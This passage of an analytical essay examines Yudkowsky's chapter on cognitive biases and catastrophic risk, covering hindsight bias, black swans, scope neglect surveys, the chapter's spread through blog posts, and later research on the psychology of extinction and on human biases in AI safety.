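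A reader called Andrew doubted that there had been credible warnings about Mars, and said he wanted the FBI to do its best against the other dangers on the list. He suggested that Yudkowsky might have a "bias-correction bias", a habit of assuming that a bias explains something because it could. Another reader, David J. Balan, said there seemed to be evidence that the people in charge of preventing terrorism had worried about something much like what happened, and that their superiors had ignored them. Yudkowsky replied, "which other 50 things were they actively worried about?"

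It's a good question, but nobody in the discussion answered it, so it doesn't show that there were 50 such things. Balan's point resembles the case of the Thiokol engineers. If specialists had already picked out this danger as more serious than the rest, the warnings were not equal and N was smaller than the total number of warnings. If the same specialists had been just as worried about 50 other plots, Yudkowsky was right about what prevention would have cost. We could find out by reading what they wrote before the attacks. In the first comment under the post, the economist Robin Hanson made the related suggestion that people should write down their forecasts in advance.

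### Black swans and lessons that are too specific

The chapter's next section extends the argument to black swans, a term from Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events. Yudkowsky reports Taleb's suggestion that hindsight bias and availability bias are the main reasons people fail to guard against such surprises.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. Yudkowsky describes a bet that pays $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. Its average result is

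0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000 = −$10.20,

so each play loses $10.20 on average. But the chance of playing 34 times without a loss is 0.98^34, or just over 50%. About half of the people who had played 34 times would be $340 ahead and have a perfect record. Taleb's real example is a trader who went six years without a bad quarter and made nearly $80 million, then lost $300 million in a single catastrophe.

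Yudkowsky also describes the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that two Nobel laureates in economics had helped to found. It had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own money, so a fall of less than 4% in the value of its holdings would wipe it out. In 1998, during the Asian currency crisis and Russia's default on its bonds, markets moved in ways that had a negligible probability under the fund's model, which was based on past data. On one day the fund lost more than $500 million. The founders later called the conditions a "10-sigma event", meaning ten standard deviations from the average. On a bell curve, a movement that large in one direction has a probability of about 1 in 10^23. As Yudkowsky says, the event was obviously not that improbable, and the model must have been wrong.

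The fund's collapse is good evidence that a model can fail badly outside the conditions it was built on. It is not clear evidence of hindsight bias, because nobody measured how predictable the founders thought past crises had been. They might have relied on too short a record without overestimating how well they could have predicted those crises.

Yudkowsky connects hindsight to such failures with an argument from Fischhoff. When people look back at an event that surprised them and feel that they could have predicted it, they miss the evidence that their picture of the world was wrong. They haven't tested that picture hard enough, so they keep it and expect it to predict the future. General preparation for the unforeseen looks like a waste to someone who believes the next disaster will be foreseeable. A reader of the 2007 post gave the example of learning at school that everyone in Europe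 knew the First World War was coming, then reading Taleb's summary of a study by the historian Niall Ferguson, which found that bond markets hadn't given war a high probability.

The argument is plausible, but the experiments support only its first step, that past events look more predictable than they were. A person who has just been surprised might also become more afraid of surprises.

Yudkowsky thinks people learn lessons from disasters that are too specific. After September 11, the US Federal Aviation Administration banned box-cutters from planes, and Americans learned not to let hijacked planes fly over cities, but they did not learn the general lesson that unexpected disasters happen and one should prepare for them. Elsewhere in the chapter he cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained before and after Hurricane Katrina that the government was guarding particular targets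 against "movie-plot" attacks at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

A specific lesson isn't necessarily bad. Banning box-cutters is cheap, and it does harm only if it takes the place of something better. NASA's response to *Challenger* was also broader than Yudkowsky's account suggests, since most of the 159 changes dealt with problems other than the one that destroyed the shuttle.

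Yet in 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam from the external fuel tank hit its wing. Vaughan saw the same normalization of deviance in how NASA had come to accept foam strikes. According to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, the newspaper *Florida Today* counted 1,672 waivers for flaws in critical systems when *Columbia* launched, twice as many as for *Challenger*. That count is weak evidence that after repairing the O-rings, NASA kept the habit that had made them dangerous, because after *Challenger* NASA began to list critical items in finer detail, which by itself nearly doubled the number of items by late 1987. The repeated acceptance of foam strikes is better evidence.

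### Who gets credit for prevention?

Yudkowsky ends his section on black swans with a passage from Taleb, who calls prevention "a silent and thankless activity". He argues that anyone can work out what a precaution cost, but if no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the precaution worked or was never needed. Taleb's point that the benefit is hidden is easy to confuse with Yudkowsky's own claim that people fail to see the cost.

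The two claims are compatible because they apply to different situations. Suppose an official faces the 20 warnings from the earlier example, spends $20 million addressing them, and nothing happens. The public sees $20 million spent on nothing, as Taleb says. If the official spends nothing and the disaster comes, people ask why nobody spent $1 million on the one problem that mattered, as Yudkowsky says.

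Field evidence supports Taleb's claim. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US election returns with disasters and government spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. This result does not test Yudkowsky's claim, because voters may fail to reward prevention without misjudging its cost. The $15 estimate does bear on whether prevention is worth its price. If it covers preparedness spending in general, and not only the measures that later proved useful, it already includes the cost of unnecessary precautions, so N × c may be far below L for ordinary natural disasters. However, an average of this kind is weak evidence about disasters that have never happened.

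Voters may also care more about preparedness than they show when they vote. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes 2022 research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who argue that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Stated support is weaker evidence than votes, but voters have few chances to reward preparedness if politicians rarely campaign on it.

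Kamin and Rachlinski draw what looks like the opposite conclusion from hindsight bias, that people who expect juries to judge them in hindsight will spend too much on precautions. But they won't necessarily overspend. If an organization has 100 warnings and acting on all of them would cost $100 million, it is still cheaper to ignore them and pay the full $50 million in damages after a disaster, even if a jury would always find the organization negligent. Overspending is more likely when blame would hurt the decision-maker more than the disaster itself would, for example when an official could lose their career over a fairly small accident.

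The two views could both be right if people spend too much on preventing the last disaster, which now looks obvious, and too little on preventing the next. The ban on box-cutters fits this explanation. Testing it would require comparing spending on the kind of disaster that has just happened with spending on unrelated dangers. If both rose together, the explanation would be wrong. Some survey evidence already counts somewhat against the claim that people overspend on the last disaster. Americans with medium or high exposure to natural disasters, such as people on hurricane coasts, are no more willing to support spending on preparedness than those with little exposure. However, Kamin and Rachlinski found people so demanding when judging others who had failed to prevent a disaster, which is different from living with a hazard.

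## What do scope neglect and the chapter's later use show about its influence?

While hindsight bias affects how predictable a disaster looks after it happens, scope neglect affects how much people care about a harm they already know of. Their concern stays almost the same when the size of the harm changes many times over. Yudkowsky introduces scope neglect with a survey about migrating birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. Three groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were dying each year, then said how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

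Other surveys in the chapter point the same way. People in four western US states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one. In a study of drinking water by Carson and Mitchell, the stated risk of death from chlorination rose about 600-fold and the average payment rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. At that rate, every tenfold increase in the risk adds about 65% to what people will pay. (The chapter gives the higher risk as 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. That would be more than a quarter of the American death rate, so either the units are wrong or some people probably didn't believe it.)

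Yudkowsky treats an explanation by Kahneman and two colleagues as the most widely accepted. In their account, people picture one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and their answer expresses how they feel about that picture. The number of birds adds a little to the feeling but doesn't multiply it. The chapter also mentions two rival explanations. People may pay whatever it takes to give themselves a warm glow, or they may have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it whatever the question. Neither rival explains the fourfold rise in the water study without an extra assumption. The Kahneman group's explanation can, but only because it leaves open how much the number adds, so it would fit almost any small increase.

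### Was the bird survey a fair test?

The bird survey grew out of the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which released about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in March 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to put a price on the damage with contingent valuation, a kind of survey that asks people what they would pay for something nobody sells, and hired a group at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reported the results. The group interviewed people in two shopping malls. The three numbers of birds in the survey roughly matched the range of deaths in real spills, from hundreds after a pipeline leak near New Jersey to perhaps 250,000 after the *Exxon Valdez*. In a foreword to the second edition, Kevin Boyle, one of the team, writes that Exxon had no influence on the choice of topics,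 but that the team kept the questions simple because they might have to explain them to a judge or jury.

Richard Carson, an economist who had helped develop such surveys, answered the critics in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). He accepts that a survey can produce scope neglect, but thinks better design can usually avoid it. Respondents who read a vague description may take a small programme as a symbol of a larger one, or doubt that anyone will carry it out. They may also see no difference between programmes that the researcher considers different. If a habitat shelters five endangered species, people will reason that buying it saves all five, even if the questionnaire mentions only two. Something similar could have happened with the birds, since a net over a pond protects every bird that comes to it.

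Carson also checked a result that Yudkowsky repeats, that people in Toronto would pay only a little more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one small region. Kahneman had published a graph but no statistical test. Carson read the values off the graph and found that people would pay about 50% more for all the lakes. He also points out that Desvousges, Kahneman and Daniel McFadden, who co-wrote the wilderness study, had all testified for oil and chemical companies before a government panel on the method, though Carson had an interest too, because his life's work was at stake.

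The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Carson asks whether people will pay more for a larger benefit, and says economic theory doesn't predict how much more. He counts over 30 tests of this on separate groups. Yudkowsky needs to show that ten times as many deaths don't produce ten times the determination to prevent them. The water study supports both men, because people paid more when the risk was higher, but nowhere near 600 times more. It is also the chapter's best evidence, because it comes from defenders of the method, who had no reason to want people to look insensitive.

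It is less clear whether this is an error. For offers to be fully proportional, the third group would have had to offer $8,000 for the birds, which few households could spare. People may also think in terms of a fair share of a cost that everyone will split. These justifications are weaker for a government dividing a budget between dangers, which is the case the chapter is about, but none of the surveys tested governments.

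Scope neglect adds to the argument about hindsight because people can foresee a disaster and still do too little to prevent it. Suppose a town would spend $1 million to prevent an accident that kills 10 people, and its willingness to pay grows as it did in the water study. It would then spend $4 million to prevent an accident that kills 6,000, although in proportion to the deaths it should spend up to $600 million. If there are 20 equally alarming warnings, and acting on each costs $1 million, the town will refuse to pay the $20 million. After the disaster, its people will see one warning that would have cost $1 million to act on and wonder how anybody could have ignored it.

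### From the draft to the blog

Most early readers probably first read these passages on a blog. Yudkowsky had written the text by August 2006, and before the book came out in 2008 he reused parts of it in posts on *Overcoming Bias*, some almost word for word. "Scope Insensitivity" describes the bird survey again. "Hindsight Bias", from August 2007, presents the chapter's experiments in the same order, and the next post, "Hindsight Devalues Science", is about readers who find the results of social science obvious once they have heard them. The book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015) reprints "Scope Insensitivity" and "Hindsight Devalues Science".

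Yudkowsky made small changes for the blog post. The chapter's "much higher" estimate of predictability becomes "vastly overestimate" in the post, which is even further from the modest average effect found in the research. The post leaves out Taleb and the hedge fund. It adds a remedy, writing down predictions in advance, whereas the chapter only says that warning a jury doesn't work. The chapter also says that hindsight bias makes people learn overly specific lessons, but doesn't explain how. According to the post, people don't see what a general policy of caution would have cost, so they take only the one precaution that now looks obvious.

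LessWrong, which now hosts the post, lists 29 other posts that mention it. The argument therefore circulated among rationalist writers, but the blog deserves as much credit for this as the chapter. When Econlib (2008) chose a favourite paragraph from the first half of the new book, it introduced the author as "Eliezer Yudkowsky of Overcoming Bias fame".

In *Heuristics and Biases* (2007), the writer Ben Casnocha, a friend to whom Yudkowsky had given a copy of the draft, called it the best discussion of the subject he had read. CBS News ran the same review, also titled *Heuristics and Biases*, for a wider audience. Casnocha gives a full paragraph to the bird example of scope neglect but only two sentences to hindsight bias, which say that events look more predictable afterwards. He doesn't mention the cost of prevention, the most original part of the draft's page on hindsight bias.

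### The warning about accusing others

The chapter repeatedly warns readers against using what they learn about biases to attack arguments they dislike. Yudkowsky describes experiments by Taber and Lodge in which students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and those who knew most about politics did this more because they had more ammunition. Yudkowsky says that learning the name of another bias also gives readers more ammunition, so the chapter may have harmed them. He put the section on overconfidence after the one on confirmation bias to give this warning first.

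That is a sensible precaution, although the experiment concerned knowledge of politics, and people who have learned about biases might use that knowledge differently. The chapter describes one case where teaching helped. When people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, they were wrong 34% of the time before training and 19% after. They should have been wrong 2% of the time, so the training removed almost half of the excess errors.

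Yudkowsky's rule is to show that an opponent has the facts wrong before diagnosing a bias. He thinks some diagnoses themselves require discussing the facts. For example, to accuse someone of the conjunction fallacy, you have to list the details that make their story improbable. An accusation of hindsight bias should likewise list the other warnings that looked just as serious at the time, but the chapter doesn't do this for *Challenger*.

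A comment under *Hindsight Bias* shows how easy it is to skip this step. The commenter's friend had joked that Marie Curie was overrated because she foolishly exposed herself to radiation. Remembering the post, the commenter replied that such caution would have required her to guard equally against every possible unknown danger, at a prohibitive cost. The friend gave in and said he hadn't really meant it. This is direct evidence that the argument about cost changed how somebody reasoned, but the commenter doesn't seem to have asked what Curie knew about radiation or what more careful handling would have required. Another reader had already accused Yudkowsky, over September 11, of seeing bias wherever it was possible.

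Two comments are too few to show that readers in general misuse the chapter, and nobody seems to have compared how people argue before and after reading it. Some readers did pass the warning on, including Casnocha, who ends his review with it. Harack cites the chapter in *Know yourself*, an essay on biases in the study of existential risk, and asks readers not to use the terms to attack other people's arguments.

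### The experiments the chapter asked for

In the paragraph that Econlib liked best, Yudkowsky guesses that very large disasters, such as human extinction, seem to put people into a different way of thinking, a "separate magisterium". People who would never hurt a child hear about a danger to everyone and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He called this an anecdotal observation and wrote that there ought to be experiments on the psychology of existential risk.

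Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) based a study in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% to 100%. People who choose the second step think extinction is uniquely bad, presumably because it also destroys the future. In the main British sample, 23% of those who answered this question chose the second step.

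Other groups answered altered versions, and the team ran all of them in the United States too:

| Version | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

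All the differences from the original are statistically significant except the one for sterility in the United States. Of the 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 24 chose the second step without prompting.

These answers are not an example of scope neglect. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so anyone who counts only the people now alive should choose it. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget the future. Yudkowsky guessed nearly the reverse, that extinction is so abstract that people stop feeling for the victims at all. The experiment doesn't refute him, because he thought this would begin with catastrophes far smaller than one that kills 80% of humanity. A direct test of his idea would have to compare extinction with something like the 1918 influenza.

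Some Americans do hold the attitude Yudkowsky described, but they are a minority. In the same team's survey of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad and about a fifth did not. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) offered a middle option in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, and about a quarter of Americans said that extinction within a century would be neither good nor bad. Another 7% called it good.

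Coleman and colleagues' results do not seem to support Yudkowsky's suggestion that people underestimate the risk of extinction because they have never seen one. The median American in their first survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median in a Chinese sample was 15%. The team cite a survey of 80 specialists whose median was 6%. Nobody knows the true figure, and the wording of the question can change the answers a great deal.

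They also tried to correct for scope neglect. They asked a thousand Americans how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to become society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people, to make the larger stakes of extinction obvious. This lowered the median answer from 20% to 9.5%. Yet when participants chose between preventing extinction and spending on things such as health care, the two groups differed by only 0.1 of a point on a seven-point scale. The groups were large enough to rule out a gain of more than about 0.3 of a point. Teaching another sample to multiply probabilities by stakes lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%, but it didn't change their priorities either.

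Scope neglect may therefore explain less of the inaction than the chapter implies. People may think the sick and the poor have a stronger claim on public money, and a better sense of scale would not change that.

The documents don't show that the chapter started this research. Schubert and colleagues cite *Global Catastrophic Risks* as a whole, rather than Yudkowsky's chapter, on the growing danger. For the argument that availability makes people neglect rare catastrophes, they cite a 2016 article by Jonathan Wiener. Coleman and colleagues don't cite the chapter either. According to the summary in CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener attributes this neglect to "the unavailability heuristic" and "mass numbing", which closely resemble Yudkowsky's first and eighth biases. But both ideas come from older psychology, so the resemblance is weak evidence that one writer influenced the other.

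### Biases in AI safety

The clearest example of later scholarship that builds on the chapter is a 2025 review by Zoé Roy-Stang and Jim Davies, *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*. They say they are extending Yudkowsky's work, and they used his chapter as one of their sources for choosing biases. They also quote his remark that the brain can't produce a thousand times the grief of one funeral.

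They apply hindsight bias to AI developers and policymakers. After a safety method fails, developers may think the failure was obvious, judge their colleagues harshly and avoid promising but risky ideas. Policymakers may concentrate on harms that have already occurred, such as discriminatory algorithms, and prepare too little for harms without precedent. The point about policymakers is close to the chapter's point about overly specific lessons. But their section on the bias omits the claim that hindsight makes the cost of prevention hard to see, as Casnocha's summary did 18 years earlier.

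Roy-Stang and Davies improve on the chapter by suggesting remedies. They recommend that teams record their reasons and forecasts when they make a decision and consult this record afterwards. They cite a laboratory study in which people who saw a list of their earlier reasons showed less hindsight bias. They ran no experiments, so their examples from AI are predictions about how people will behave. They also repeat the bird survey without mentioning the dispute over it.

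At least one later writer on the subject chose findings more carefully than Yudkowsky did. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, an overview cut from a 2018 draft on AI and human survival, picked findings that had replicated well, because many experiments on biases had not.

The chapter also contains a forecast about AI, which Yudkowsky includes only to reject. He had once believed there was a 90% chance that somebody would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018. By the time he wrote the chapter, this seemed to him "complete gibberish", because he couldn't say where the numbers had come from. He gave up the forecast because he had no good reason for such precise numbers, and later events could not have given him one. Readers who know how far AI had come by 2025 may still feel that he was right the first time, or that he was obviously wrong, depending on what they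 count as AI.
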